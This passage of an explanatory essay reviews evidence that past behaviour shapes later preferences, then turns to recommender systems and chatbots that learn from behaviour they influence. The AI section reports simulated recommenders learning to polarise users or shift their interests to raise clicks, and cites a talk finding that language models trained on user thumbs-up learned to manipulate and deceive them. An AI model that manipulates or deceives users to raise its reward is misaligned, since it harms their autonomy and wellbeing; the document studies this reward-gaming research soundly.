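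An experiment can avoid the problem. If the company could make a random half of its users open the app tonight and stop the rest from opening it, then in the first case about half of each group would open it tomorrow. In the second case, 68% of one group and 32% of the other would.

True state dependence, as Heckman defines it, covers any change in "preferences, prices, or constraints" that results from past experience, so it need not involve preferences. A woman who has worked for five years may have come to like working more, but she may also earn a higher wage or no longer have to look for a job. Field researchers therefore have to show both that behaviour had an effect and that the effect came through preferences, and they have been much more successful at the first.

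### Buying the same brand again

Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied this tendency in American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They used a very flexible model of how tastes differ between households, so that a lasting preference for one brand would not be mistaken for an effect of the last purchase. The tendency remained, and temporary preferences for a brand did not explain it either.

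They then compared three reasons a purchase might influence the next one. A household might stick with a brand because looking for alternatives takes effort. It might still be learning how good the brands are, in which case the influence of past purchases should weaken with experience. Or buying a brand might increase its appeal, which they call loyalty. Of the three, only the loyalty explanation fitted the data.

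This study is one of the few in the field to test a change in preferences against specific rival explanations. Its main weakness is that purchases were not assigned at random, so the result depends on the statistical model. Keane (1997) had found that estimates of state dependence shrink, but do not disappear, as models allow for more differences between households. Another problem is that the first purchase in a household's record already reflects its tastes and earlier purchases, which the analyst cannot see. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) found that common ways of handling this problem can make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long.

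"Loyalty" in the model is also a broad term, covering any bonus that a brand gets from being the last one bought. The bonus could arise because the household now thinks more highly of the margarine, or because the shopper reaches for the same tub without thinking. The study therefore gives good evidence that purchases affect later purchases, but weaker evidence that they affect preferences in the sense used here.

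### Moving to another region

In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) looked much further into people's pasts. A brand of coffee or mayonnaise can dominate one part of the United States and sell poorly in another. They combined purchase records from tens of thousands of households with a survey of where household members had lived. They then compared people who had moved between states with people who had always lived in the same place.

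When people move to another state, their brand choices immediately shift about 60% of the way from the old state's pattern to the new one's. If a brand has 70% of the market where they grew up and 30% where they live now, they will choose it 46% of the time, on average, soon after arriving. The remaining gap of 16 percentage points takes more than twenty years to halve, and the researchers could still detect it in people who had moved fifty years earlier.

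The immediate change in migrants' purchases shows how much the choice setting matters, since the new shops have different prices, displays and stock. The setting is a weaker explanation for the slow change that follows, because migrants and their neighbours use the same shops. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the slow change to brand preferences formed earlier in life, and estimate that these account for 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

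People do not move at random, but probably few chose a state for the brands that are popular there. A more serious limitation is that the researchers mostly compared different people who had moved at different times, so someone who moved in 1960 may differ from someone who moved in 2000 in ways that affect what they buy. People are also exposed to a state's leading brand in ways other than buying it. A child in a state where one coffee dominates sees its advertisements, smells it at breakfast and hears adults praise it. The gap could come from any of this, so only part of it may be an effect of the migrants' own behaviour.

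This is still stronger evidence about preferences than most field studies provide. Trying another coffee costs little and takes no skill, so switching costs and ability are poor explanations for a gap that lasts for decades. Lack of information is also an unlikely explanation after twenty years in the new state. However, purchase records cannot rule out habit.

### Paying people to go to the gym

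In the next group of studies, the researchers themselves changed people's behaviour. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) ran two experiments with students whose fees already included gym membership. In Chicago, they gave 120 students a leaflet about the benefits of exercise and divided them into three groups of 40. The first group was not paid to visit the gym. The second received $25 for going at least once in a week. The third received the same $25 and then another $100 for eight further visits over four weeks.

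In San Diego, all 156 students who completed the study received $175 for attending three sessions at which researchers took physical measurements. Some had no other obligation, some also had to visit the gym once within a month, and others had to visit it eight times in that month. Because the payment was the same, extra money could not explain a difference between the groups. Both studies used the gyms' electronic records to count visits before and after the intervention month.

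| Group | Visits a week before | Visits a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no required visits | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, eight further visits | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, no required visits | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

In both places, the eight-visit group increased its attendance by about two-thirds of a visit a week more than the group with no required visits. The whole increase came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. Attendance among regular gym-goers fell slightly, perhaps because the requirement weakened their own motivation, but the fall was too small to be sure. One required visit made little difference, so simply introducing students to the gym was not enough.

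Charness and Gneezy saw no sign that the effect was fading, but they could follow the students for only 7 weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego before the academic year ended. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, followed people for longer. They recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who said they did not exercise regularly, and analysed data from 111. Everyone received $25 for one visit in the first week. Half were then offered $100 for going twice a week for four weeks, and about 80% of them did.

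Over the next eight weeks, this group went to the gym 0.19 more times a week than the others, which roughly doubled average attendance but was less than a third of the effect in Chicago. Most people seem to have changed little, while a smaller number went about 1 to 1.5 more times a week. Then the university closed for four weeks and almost nobody went. When it reopened, the difference between the groups was below 0.1 visits a week and no longer statistically significant. Temporary payments have also often had modest lasting effects or none in other experiments with gym members.

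Acland and Levy call the effect habit formation, following economists who use the term whenever past consumption makes present consumption more attractive. They point out that the effect could also arise if some people discovered that they enjoyed the gym more than they expected, or if others made friends there. They think a short-lived habit is more likely, because either of these changes should have survived a four-week break. However, a new semester also brings a new timetable, so people may have lost the free hour when they used to meet their gym friends.

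Fitness is another possible route. In San Diego, the percentage of body fat fell among the students with eight required visits, while the other groups' average rose. Exercise may have become easier for them, which is a change in capability, and a few weeks without exercise could have reversed that too.

The gym experiments show that behaviour can affect later behaviour for a few months. The visit counts do not measure whether the students had come to rank an hour at the gym above other ways of spending it. The students also seem not to have foreseen the effect very well. Before the paid month, participants at Berkeley predicted that they would later go 2.5 to 5.5 times as often as they actually did. Predictions then fell in both groups, but they fell by less among those who had been paid, as one would expect if they had not anticipated getting used to the gym.

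### Handwashing in West Bengal

A habit may form more easily around something people do at the same time every day than around occasional gym visits. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave households in rural India liquid soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. The experiment covered 2,943 households in 105 villages, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*. More than half of the households had told the researchers, unprompted, that they did not wash with soap because they lacked the habit.

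*Making healthy practices habitual* (American Economic Association, 2022) describes a study in which some households received only a dispenser. Others also learned that the researchers were monitoring them and received regular reports on how often they washed their hands before dinner. Another group earned tickets for washing, which they could exchange for household goods. While it could earn tickets, this group washed on 62% of evenings, compared with 36% among households with only a dispenser.

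The researchers stopped the reports and tickets after four months. Households that had earned tickets kept washing more than those with only a dispenser for several months, then fell back to the same level. But the following winter, when respiratory infections are most common, they washed nearly twice as often as the dispenser-only households.

The simplest model of habit, in which a stock of past behaviour fades steadily, does not easily explain this return. Once the difference between the groups had disappeared, their stocks should have been nearly equal, and a new winter should have affected both groups alike. The American Economic Association's summary treats the result as a seasonal habit, which fits the psychologists' idea that a setting can trigger an action. But the households might instead have come to believe that washing is important in winter, which would have given them a better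 reason to wash without creating an automatic tendency to do so.

The experiment also tested whether people understand their own habits. Two months in advance, the researchers told some households that monitoring would begin on a certain date. *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that these households washed 39% more than households not expecting monitoring, and that the difference grew as the date approached. This makes sense if people know that washing now will make washing easier later. Households expecting their ticket payments to triple did not increase their washing in advance in the same way, but tripling the payments had little effect on washing even when it happened.

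Hussam and colleagues regard the anticipation result as evidence against learning, because they had changed only the future benefits of washing and not its health benefits. All households knew from the start that a lottery would decide who got the later monitoring, so being chosen should not have suggested that washing was especially valuable. Still, a household that expects monitoring in two months may already feel watched. The result is convincing evidence of lasting changes in behaviour, but the sensor only counted uses of the dispenser, so the changes could reflect habit, belief or preference, and perhaps different ones in different households.

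### Paying people to use their phones less

Past behaviour also influenced later behaviour when researchers paid people to do less of something. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults through social media advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers.

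During those weeks, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, about a third of the original effect, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that, about a fifth. Omar's viewing follows a similar path when the company turns autoplay off. It changes immediately, then slowly returns towards its old level.

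In the model, the slow part comes from a change in what Omar wants, but in the experiment it may have another source. To earn the money, people probably deleted apps, turned off notifications or left their phones in another room. If they did not undo these changes when the payments stopped, their earlier behaviour kept their use low by altering their choice setting. Some may also have moved their browsing to a laptop, where the app could not record it. The experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting most people's routines.

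Another part of the study suggests that many participants already wanted to use their phones less. When the researchers offered some of them a way to set daily limits on their own phone use, they cut it substantially without being paid. Like Dana, they may have preferred a shorter evening on the phone all along. If so, their behaviour moved closer to a preference that had not changed.

Unlike the households in West Bengal, these participants showed little sign of planning for their habits. Those who knew that payments were coming could have made the money easier to earn by cutting down early, but Allcott and colleagues concluded that people largely overlook such effects. The difference may be due to the behaviour, since villagers talk openly about whether they have the habit of washing, while few people think that each glance at a phone makes the next more likely.

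### Voting and opinions of presidents

All the studies so far measured what people did. Political researchers can ask people for their evaluations directly, but then have to rely on what people say. In *Sticking with Your Vote*, Mullainathan and Washington (2009) asked whether voting for a president makes people think better of him. They used American surveys from two years after presidential elections to compare young people who had been just old enough to vote with those who had been just too young. Comparing voters with non-voters would not have answered this, because people vote for candidates they already like.

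Opinions of the president were more polarised among people who had been eligible to vote, meaning that supporters and opponents of his party were further apart. The same age groups showed no such gap in surveys where they had not differed in eligibility, so being a year or two older was not the cause. Mullainathan and Washington also found that opinions were more polarised about senators elected in presidential election years, when turnout is higher, than about those elected in other years.

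Since eligibility depends on a birthday, earlier political opinions are unlikely to explain the result. But people who can vote may pay more attention to the campaign, talk about it more and receive more leaflets. Each of these could harden their views even if they didn't vote. The comparison of senators has a similar weakness, because presidential campaigns affect how people see every candidate on the ballot.

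Elinder (2012), in *Correcting Mistakes*, made the same comparison as Mullainathan and Washington, between eligible and ineligible young people, in Sweden and the United States, and found no effect on a range of political attitudes. He used attitudes reported shortly before an election, when they are a good guide to how people will vote. If Mullainathan and Washington's result were correct, it would be closer to showing a changed preference than the gym or handwashing studies are, because rating a president is an evaluation and involves no habit or switching cost. Given Elinder's results, however, it is weak evidence that voting has this effect.

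### Military service

Conscription is a harsher test, because it makes people do something demanding that many would not have chosen. Where a lottery or a cut-off date decides who serves, researchers can compare men who served with otherwise similar men who did not. If people adjust their opinions to fit their actions, those who served should come to think more favourably of the army or the government that sent them.

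*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, argues that past behaviour does not change preferences outside the laboratory. It draws on studies of conscription in democracies and authoritarian states and concludes that conscripts do not come to justify their forced service. It adds that students who go through harsher fraternity initiations do not show more solidarity with the group, although dissonance theory predicts that people will value what they have suffered for.

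This evidence is less of a problem for the original theory than for the view that doing something is enough to make people favour it, whatever their reasons for doing it. Like the students whom Festinger and Carlsmith paid $20, a conscript who would have gone to prison for refusing had a strong reason for what he did, so the original theory predicts little change in his opinion. The fraternity members are a better test of dissonance because they had a choice, but nobody assigned them to harsh or mild initiations at random.

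Conscription also changes much more than behaviour. A soldier gains skills, loses income, meets people from other regions and may see combat. Even if the draft were random, researchers could not tell which of these had changed his opinions.

Comparing men by their draft lottery numbers may not show that military service changed their political opinions, because the risk of being drafted may also have changed them. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) studied American men who had been bound for college and became subject to the 1969 draft lottery, which assigned a number to each date of birth. Men with low numbers, who were most likely to be called up, became more opposed to the Vietnam War, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. Traces of the difference remained when researchers interviewed them again decades later. Erikson and Stoker measured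 the effect of being at risk of the draft, whether or not a man went on to serve. An analyst who used the lottery numbers to estimate how service changes political opinions would count the effect of that risk as an effect of service.

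## What happens when an AI system learns from the behaviour it influences?

The payments for going to the gym stayed the same whatever the students did. A *recommender system*, the software that picks which items an app shows each user, responds to its users. It records what Dana watches, estimates what she prefers, and uses the estimate to choose what she sees next:

preference → behaviour → estimate of preference → choice setting → behaviour

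The new choice setting may also change her preference, either directly or through what she then does. The two-way graph in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) has an arrow from behaviour to choice setting. A recommender can change the setting after every clip, and differently for each person. An AI assistant also becomes part of this loop if it remembers earlier conversations, or if its developer trains later versions on users' responses.

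### Has the system learned its users or changed them?

A recommender's predictions usually improve as it collects data. In *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), Ashton and Franklin point out that this may happen because the system has learned about its users, but also because the users have changed or because the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

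Suppose Maya joins an app that has only two topics, football and gardening. Let p be the share of her viewing that would go to football if the feed contained equal amounts of both. It starts at 0.55, a slight lean towards football. When football makes up a share f of the feed, its share of what she watches is

w = fp / [fp + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

so she watches more football if she likes it more, and also if she sees more of it. Each week, the recommender gives football the same share of the new feed as it had of last week's viewing.

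The first feed is evenly split, and 55% of what she watches is football. The second feed is therefore 55% football, and because she also prefers football, it rises to 60% of her viewing. The table shows ten weeks of this in two versions, one where her preference never changes and one where it moves toward her viewing, with p(t+1) = 0.8p(t) + 0.2w(t). The feedback coefficient of 0.2 is the same as Omar's, but her preference has no baseline to return to.

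| Week | Football viewing, preference fixed | Football viewing, preference follows viewing | Her preference (p) in the version where it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 65% | 66% | 56% |
| 5 | 73% | 80% | 61% |
| 7 | 80% | 94% | 69% |
| 10 | 88% | over 99% | 83% |

Even when Maya's preference stays fixed, football rises from 55% of her viewing in the first week to 88% in the tenth. A program that always guessed "football" would also go from 55% to 88% accuracy because the feed had narrowed, without learning anything new about her.

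A company that can experiment can sometimes tell whether its system is doing a good job or has altered its users so that it appears to, although Ashton and Franklin conclude that this becomes impossible. With an even feed in the tenth week, Maya's football viewing would fall back to 55% if her preference had stayed the same, but only to 83% if it had followed her viewing. If the company knows the formula, it can also calculate p from the feed and her viewing. In week five of the version where her preference changes, the feed is 72% football and she watches 80%, so p must be 0.61. But if Maya also tends to watch whatever comes first, which the formula leaves out, the company will mistake some of the effect of the ordering for a preference.

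The drift occurs because the recommender treats her viewing as a record of her preference, although the feed partly produced that viewing. Ashton and Franklin describe a similar process across many users, in which popular items get recommended more often and so become more popular. The company then trains and tests its next algorithm on data that the last one influenced.

Maya's recommender keeps topics in proportion to her past interests, which engineers call calibration. This slows the drift without stopping it. A recommender that always showed the likelier topic would have filled her feed with football in the second week. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated readers and a recommender with 40,000 annotated news articles, and also found that calibration slowed political polarisation but left plenty of room for improvement.

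### When changing users raises the score

The rule for Maya's feed doesn't reward changing her preference, but other systems score higher if their users change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The users can become easier to predict without anyone changing their mind. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, leaving an audience that is more predictable. A company that tracked only its average user could mistake this change in audience for a change in preferences.

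Whether a system learns to change its users depends largely on how far into the future its objective extends. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of gardening clips and 40% of football clips, but would click on 80% of football clips after seeing ten of them. Over 100 clips, a feed of gardening gets 60 clicks. A feed of football gets 4 from the first ten clips and 72 from the other ninety, 76 in all. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the next clip will never start on football, because a gardening clip is more likely to get that click. A system that maximises total clicks will start on football if the feed is expected to be longer than 20 clips. Developers often train the second kind of system with *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and adjusts to increase its total reward over many steps.

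Krueger and colleagues found that an obvious precaution, making the system short-sighted, can fail. They used population-based training, which runs several copies of a system side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Even if each copy looks only one step ahead, the selection favours those that did best over the whole interval, including any that did well because their users had changed. In a simulated recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A company would do something similar if it ran two short-sighted recommenders for three months and kept the one that people watched more.

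They also tried moving each copy to a different set of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from having changed the previous set. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated recommender.

Everitt and colleagues developed a way to find such incentives from a causal graph. An analyst looks for paths that lead from the system's decision to its reward. If a path passes through some variable, the system may be able to raise its reward by influencing that variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this to a recommender of political news and find the path

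recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Even with this path, a system will learn to change people's interests only if some change in interests increases the reward and the system discovers that change during training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender system would learn to polarise its users to get more clicks. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each user 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes people more attached to their own side. For left-wing users, the trained system first recommended centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. It then recommended mostly right-wing posts for a while, even though these users seldom clicked on them. This made the users more left-wing, so the system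 could then get more clicks by recommending left-wing posts. The system learned strategies that exploited polarisation for every user except the centrist.

The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of posts from the other side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that some field experiments found that showing people more content from the opposing party increased polarisation, while others found that it reduced it. If such posts make people more moderate, this strategy will not work, though another might.

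Chatbots can have the same incentive. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that language models trained to get a thumbs-up from users learned to manipulate and deceive them.

One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by an early model of the user's preferences, so that it gets no extra reward for changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting recommendations suited to their old interests. A better remedy would have to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

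### Estimating and penalising the shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies forecast these changes before releasing a recommender. They start with records of what users saw and what they chose. Like the company that works backwards from Maya's viewing, they assume that the better an item fits someone's current preferences, the more likely that person is to pick it. They then train a neural network to estimate, from each user's history, the preferences that best predict the next choice.

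Researchers forecast the effects of a new recommender by letting it offer items to a simulated user. The network estimates the user's preferences, the assumed rule determines which item the user picks, and the program adds that pick to the history and repeats the process. Combining many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change across all users.

The forecast does not say which changes are a problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the new preferences with a baseline that they regard as reasonably safe. One baseline is the preferences users started with. Another, which they call "natural", is the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. The measure of distance is

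D = Σ E[x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·u_safe(t)]

where x(t) describes the item that the user chose at time t, u(t) the preferences they have under the recommender, and u_safe(t) the baseline. E stands for the expected value.

Under the mere-exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues, five prank clips in a row changed Dana's preferences from 0.8 for cooking and 0.2 for pranks to 0.47 and 0.53. If she now picks another prank clip, it adds 0.33 to D, because it is worth 0.53 to her now and would have been worth 0.2 at the start. Only items she chooses count, so if she lost interest in documentaries because the app never showed her any, that loss would not add to D.

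A company can also use the baselines in training, by rewarding the recommender for items that users would value under their current, initial and natural preferences. Dana's natural preferences, after five randomly chosen clips under the same rule, would average about 0.68 for cooking and 0.32 for pranks. If all three sets of preferences have equal weight, a prank clip scores 0.53 + 0.20 + 0.32 = 1.05, and a cooking clip scores 0.47 + 0.80 + 0.68 = 1.95. The recommender would therefore go back to showing cooking clips, even though Dana now slightly prefers pranks. Whether this serves her depends on which of her preferences should count.

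Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items these users chose over ten steps, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
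| Looks one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Looks many steps ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender performed best when judged by users' current preferences and worst when judged by the other two. It had shifted users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and they would originally have found the recommended items worthless. The short-sighted recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the far-sighted recommender largely fixed the problem but reduced its engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would consider so.

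The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, by making users choose more predictably in some regions than in others. Real users may not behave this way. The network's forecasts were also least accurate where accuracy mattered most, for the far-sighted recommender trained without a penalty on the network's simulated users. That recommender's three scores added up to 3.36, but the network estimated them at 7.17. The network's estimates still placed it well below the penalised version.

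The assumed rule could be a more serious problem with real data. If Omar opens the app out of habit, the method will count this as a preference. The forecasts also require records from varied recommenders, because a network trained on users' responses to only one recommender has little evidence of how they would respond to another.

In both simulations, the content the system shows users changes their preferences. A user who ignored every right-wing post they were shown would become just as polarised as one who read them all. These models therefore concern the arrow from choice setting to preference. An experiment on people can test the arrow from behaviour to preference only if it changes what people do, whether or not it also changes what they see.

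### Changing what people see on X

Piccardi and colleagues mainly changed what people saw. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, who installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. It left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

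Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects only just reached statistical significance. They are similar in size even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect, or the estimates may be imprecise. Anger and sadness also changed while participants were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

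The changes to the feed had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked or reposted, so their own behaviour probably did not cause the change in warmth. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can alter people's evaluations within days, but it has little bearing on whether people's behaviour can alter them.

Twitter's own ranking appears to have increased hostility towards political opponents. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets selected by the ranking with those in a chronological feed. The selected tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading them.

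### Changing what people choose

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some participants got lists in which three of the four videos shared the slant of the one they had just watched, while others got evenly balanced lists.

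The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions on the policy. The liberal share of chosen videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Nearly all the differences in opinion were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants had no choice of video, and some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues report only minimal changes in attitudes across all four experiments.

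Participants in the first three experiments chose the videos themselves, so these results bear on the arrow from behaviour to preference. But the slanted lists changed their behaviour very little. With four choices each, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to half of a video per person, so even a strong effect of choosing would be hard to see. The surveys could detect larger changes, since moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. The sessions also lasted only 23 minutes on average, so the results don't show what months of slanted recommendations would do. The researchers also didn't test whether people came to want more slanted videos, which is closer to what an app could change about Dana.

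Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, followed people for longer. In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also showed posts from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

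Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed neither their opinions nor the accounts they followed. This group was about three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. Neither switch significantly affected party identification, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

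Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people find accounts through the algorithm and keep following them after they leave it. They collected lists of followed accounts only once, at the end, so they infer this from the similarity between people who left the algorithm and people who stayed on it. If they are right, a list of followed accounts works like a habit stock that does not fade. Omar's preference slowly recovers when the company turns autoplay off, but a user's chronological feed will keep showing posts from the same activists until the user unfollows them.

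This is the strongest evidence from a real platform that behaviour is part of the loop. The user's own action, following an account, changes what they see later, which may then affect their opinions:

algorithmic feed → following → later feed → opinions

The experiment assigned only the type of feed, so it cannot separate the effect of following accounts from the effect of seeing algorithmic posts for seven weeks. The share of people who followed any conservative account differed by less than four percentage points between the groups, so new follows probably explain only part of the change in opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality.

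### Wanting and liking a chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what people want from a product more directly than research on political opinions does. They recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and sought a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each person to one version, and to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

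In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. But those with the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

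Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that wanting and liking diverged, as in Berridge's account of addiction. On average, the two moved in opposite directions. But people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have shown that pattern if each person's wanting and liking had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, and there the warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

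The assigned versions changed the chatbot's behaviour, while everyone was supposed to have the same number of conversations. The assigned topics come closer to changing the user's own behaviour, because they determined what people talked about. People who discussed personal matters ended up 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who discussed politics, although they found the conversations no more engaging over the month and rated them less helpful. Their emotional health was also slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. This supports a causal arrow from behaviour to what people want, but the topic also changed the chatbot's replies, so the experiment cannot show whether the users' behaviour or those replies were responsible.

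Another 1,506 people had just one conversation, and neither the version nor the topic had a significant effect on their wish for companionship a month later. The effect may therefore require repeated use. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so they could not directly test the effect of repetition.

Almost all of these results come from survey answers. To measure behaviour too, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the month. Overall, 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who did not. But people with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

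## What can stated preferences tell us about a preference that may have moved?

People who had spent a month talking to a warm chatbot said they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. They may have come to want it more, but someone who has talked to a chatbot every weekday might also give a higher answer because admitting to it has become less embarrassing, or because they recall how often they did it and infer that they want it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to treat a stated preference as a measurement and ask what affects the answer besides the preference itself.

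The *reporting function* is the rule that turns a preference, along with everything else that influences the answer, into a stated preference. In its simplest form it is a sum:

R(t) = P(t) + M(t) + W(t) + A(t) + e(t)

R is the answer and P the preference. M is the influence of remembered behaviour, W that of the question's wording and layout, A that of social pressure (from the audience a person imagines), and e is noise. Each has its own arrow:

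preference → stated preference

past behaviour → memory → stated preference

question wording → stated preference

social pressure → stated preference

chance → stated preference

Suppose Omar would most like to spend five hours a week on the app. He remembers watching more than that lately, which adds an hour to his answer. The survey's answer options go up to 40 hours, which makes a high number look ordinary and adds half an hour. He takes off 1.2 hours to avoid seeming idle. A passing good mood adds 0.2 hours, so he answers 5.5 hours.

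If the company only wants to know whether his preference has changed, it can ignore any influence on his answers that stays the same. If he always understates by an hour, the error cancels when the company subtracts one answer from another. When it compares two randomly assigned groups, the wording and social pressure should be much the same for both, and noise averages out if the groups are large. The influence of memory is harder to remove, because autoplay changes what people do and so gives the two groups different behaviour to remember.

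### Two models that fit the same data

In the original autoplay model, Omar's preference rises from 5 to 7 hours after the company turns autoplay on. In a rival model his preference stays at 5, and a habit stock H grows instead:

H(t+1) = 0.9H(t) + 0.2C

B(t) = 5 + C + H(t)

R(t) = 5 + H(t)

C is again the number of hours autoplay adds. The habit makes Omar open the app more often. It also raises his survey answer, because when asked how many hours he would like, he thinks of the evenings when he opened the app himself and assumes that he wanted to. He leaves out the hours autoplay added, which he blames on the app. H therefore replaces M in the reporting function.

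| Weeks since autoplay began | Viewing (both models) | Answer (both models) | Preference, original model | Preference, rival model | Habit stock, rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Eventually | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The models agree in every week and for any use of autoplay, because 5 + H follows the same rule as P did. If the company turned autoplay off, or turned it on for a random half of its users, it would see the same viewing and the same answers under either model. Stopping Omar after three hours a week may not distinguish the models either. The habit equation is equivalent to H(t+1) = 0.7H(t) + 0.2[B(t) − 5], in which the stock gains a fifth of every hour he watches beyond five. If the habit works like this, the limit lowers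 H to about −1.3, and he says he wants 3.7 hours, as he would in the original model.

Which model is right matters to Omar, because he watches one hour a week more than he wants if his preference has moved to 7, and three hours more if it is still 5.

The match is exact only because Omar's answer leaves out the hours that autoplay added. If his answer also reflected those hours, it would jump as soon as he had them to remember, which the slow change in the original model could not explain. A gradual rise in his answers, however, fits either model.

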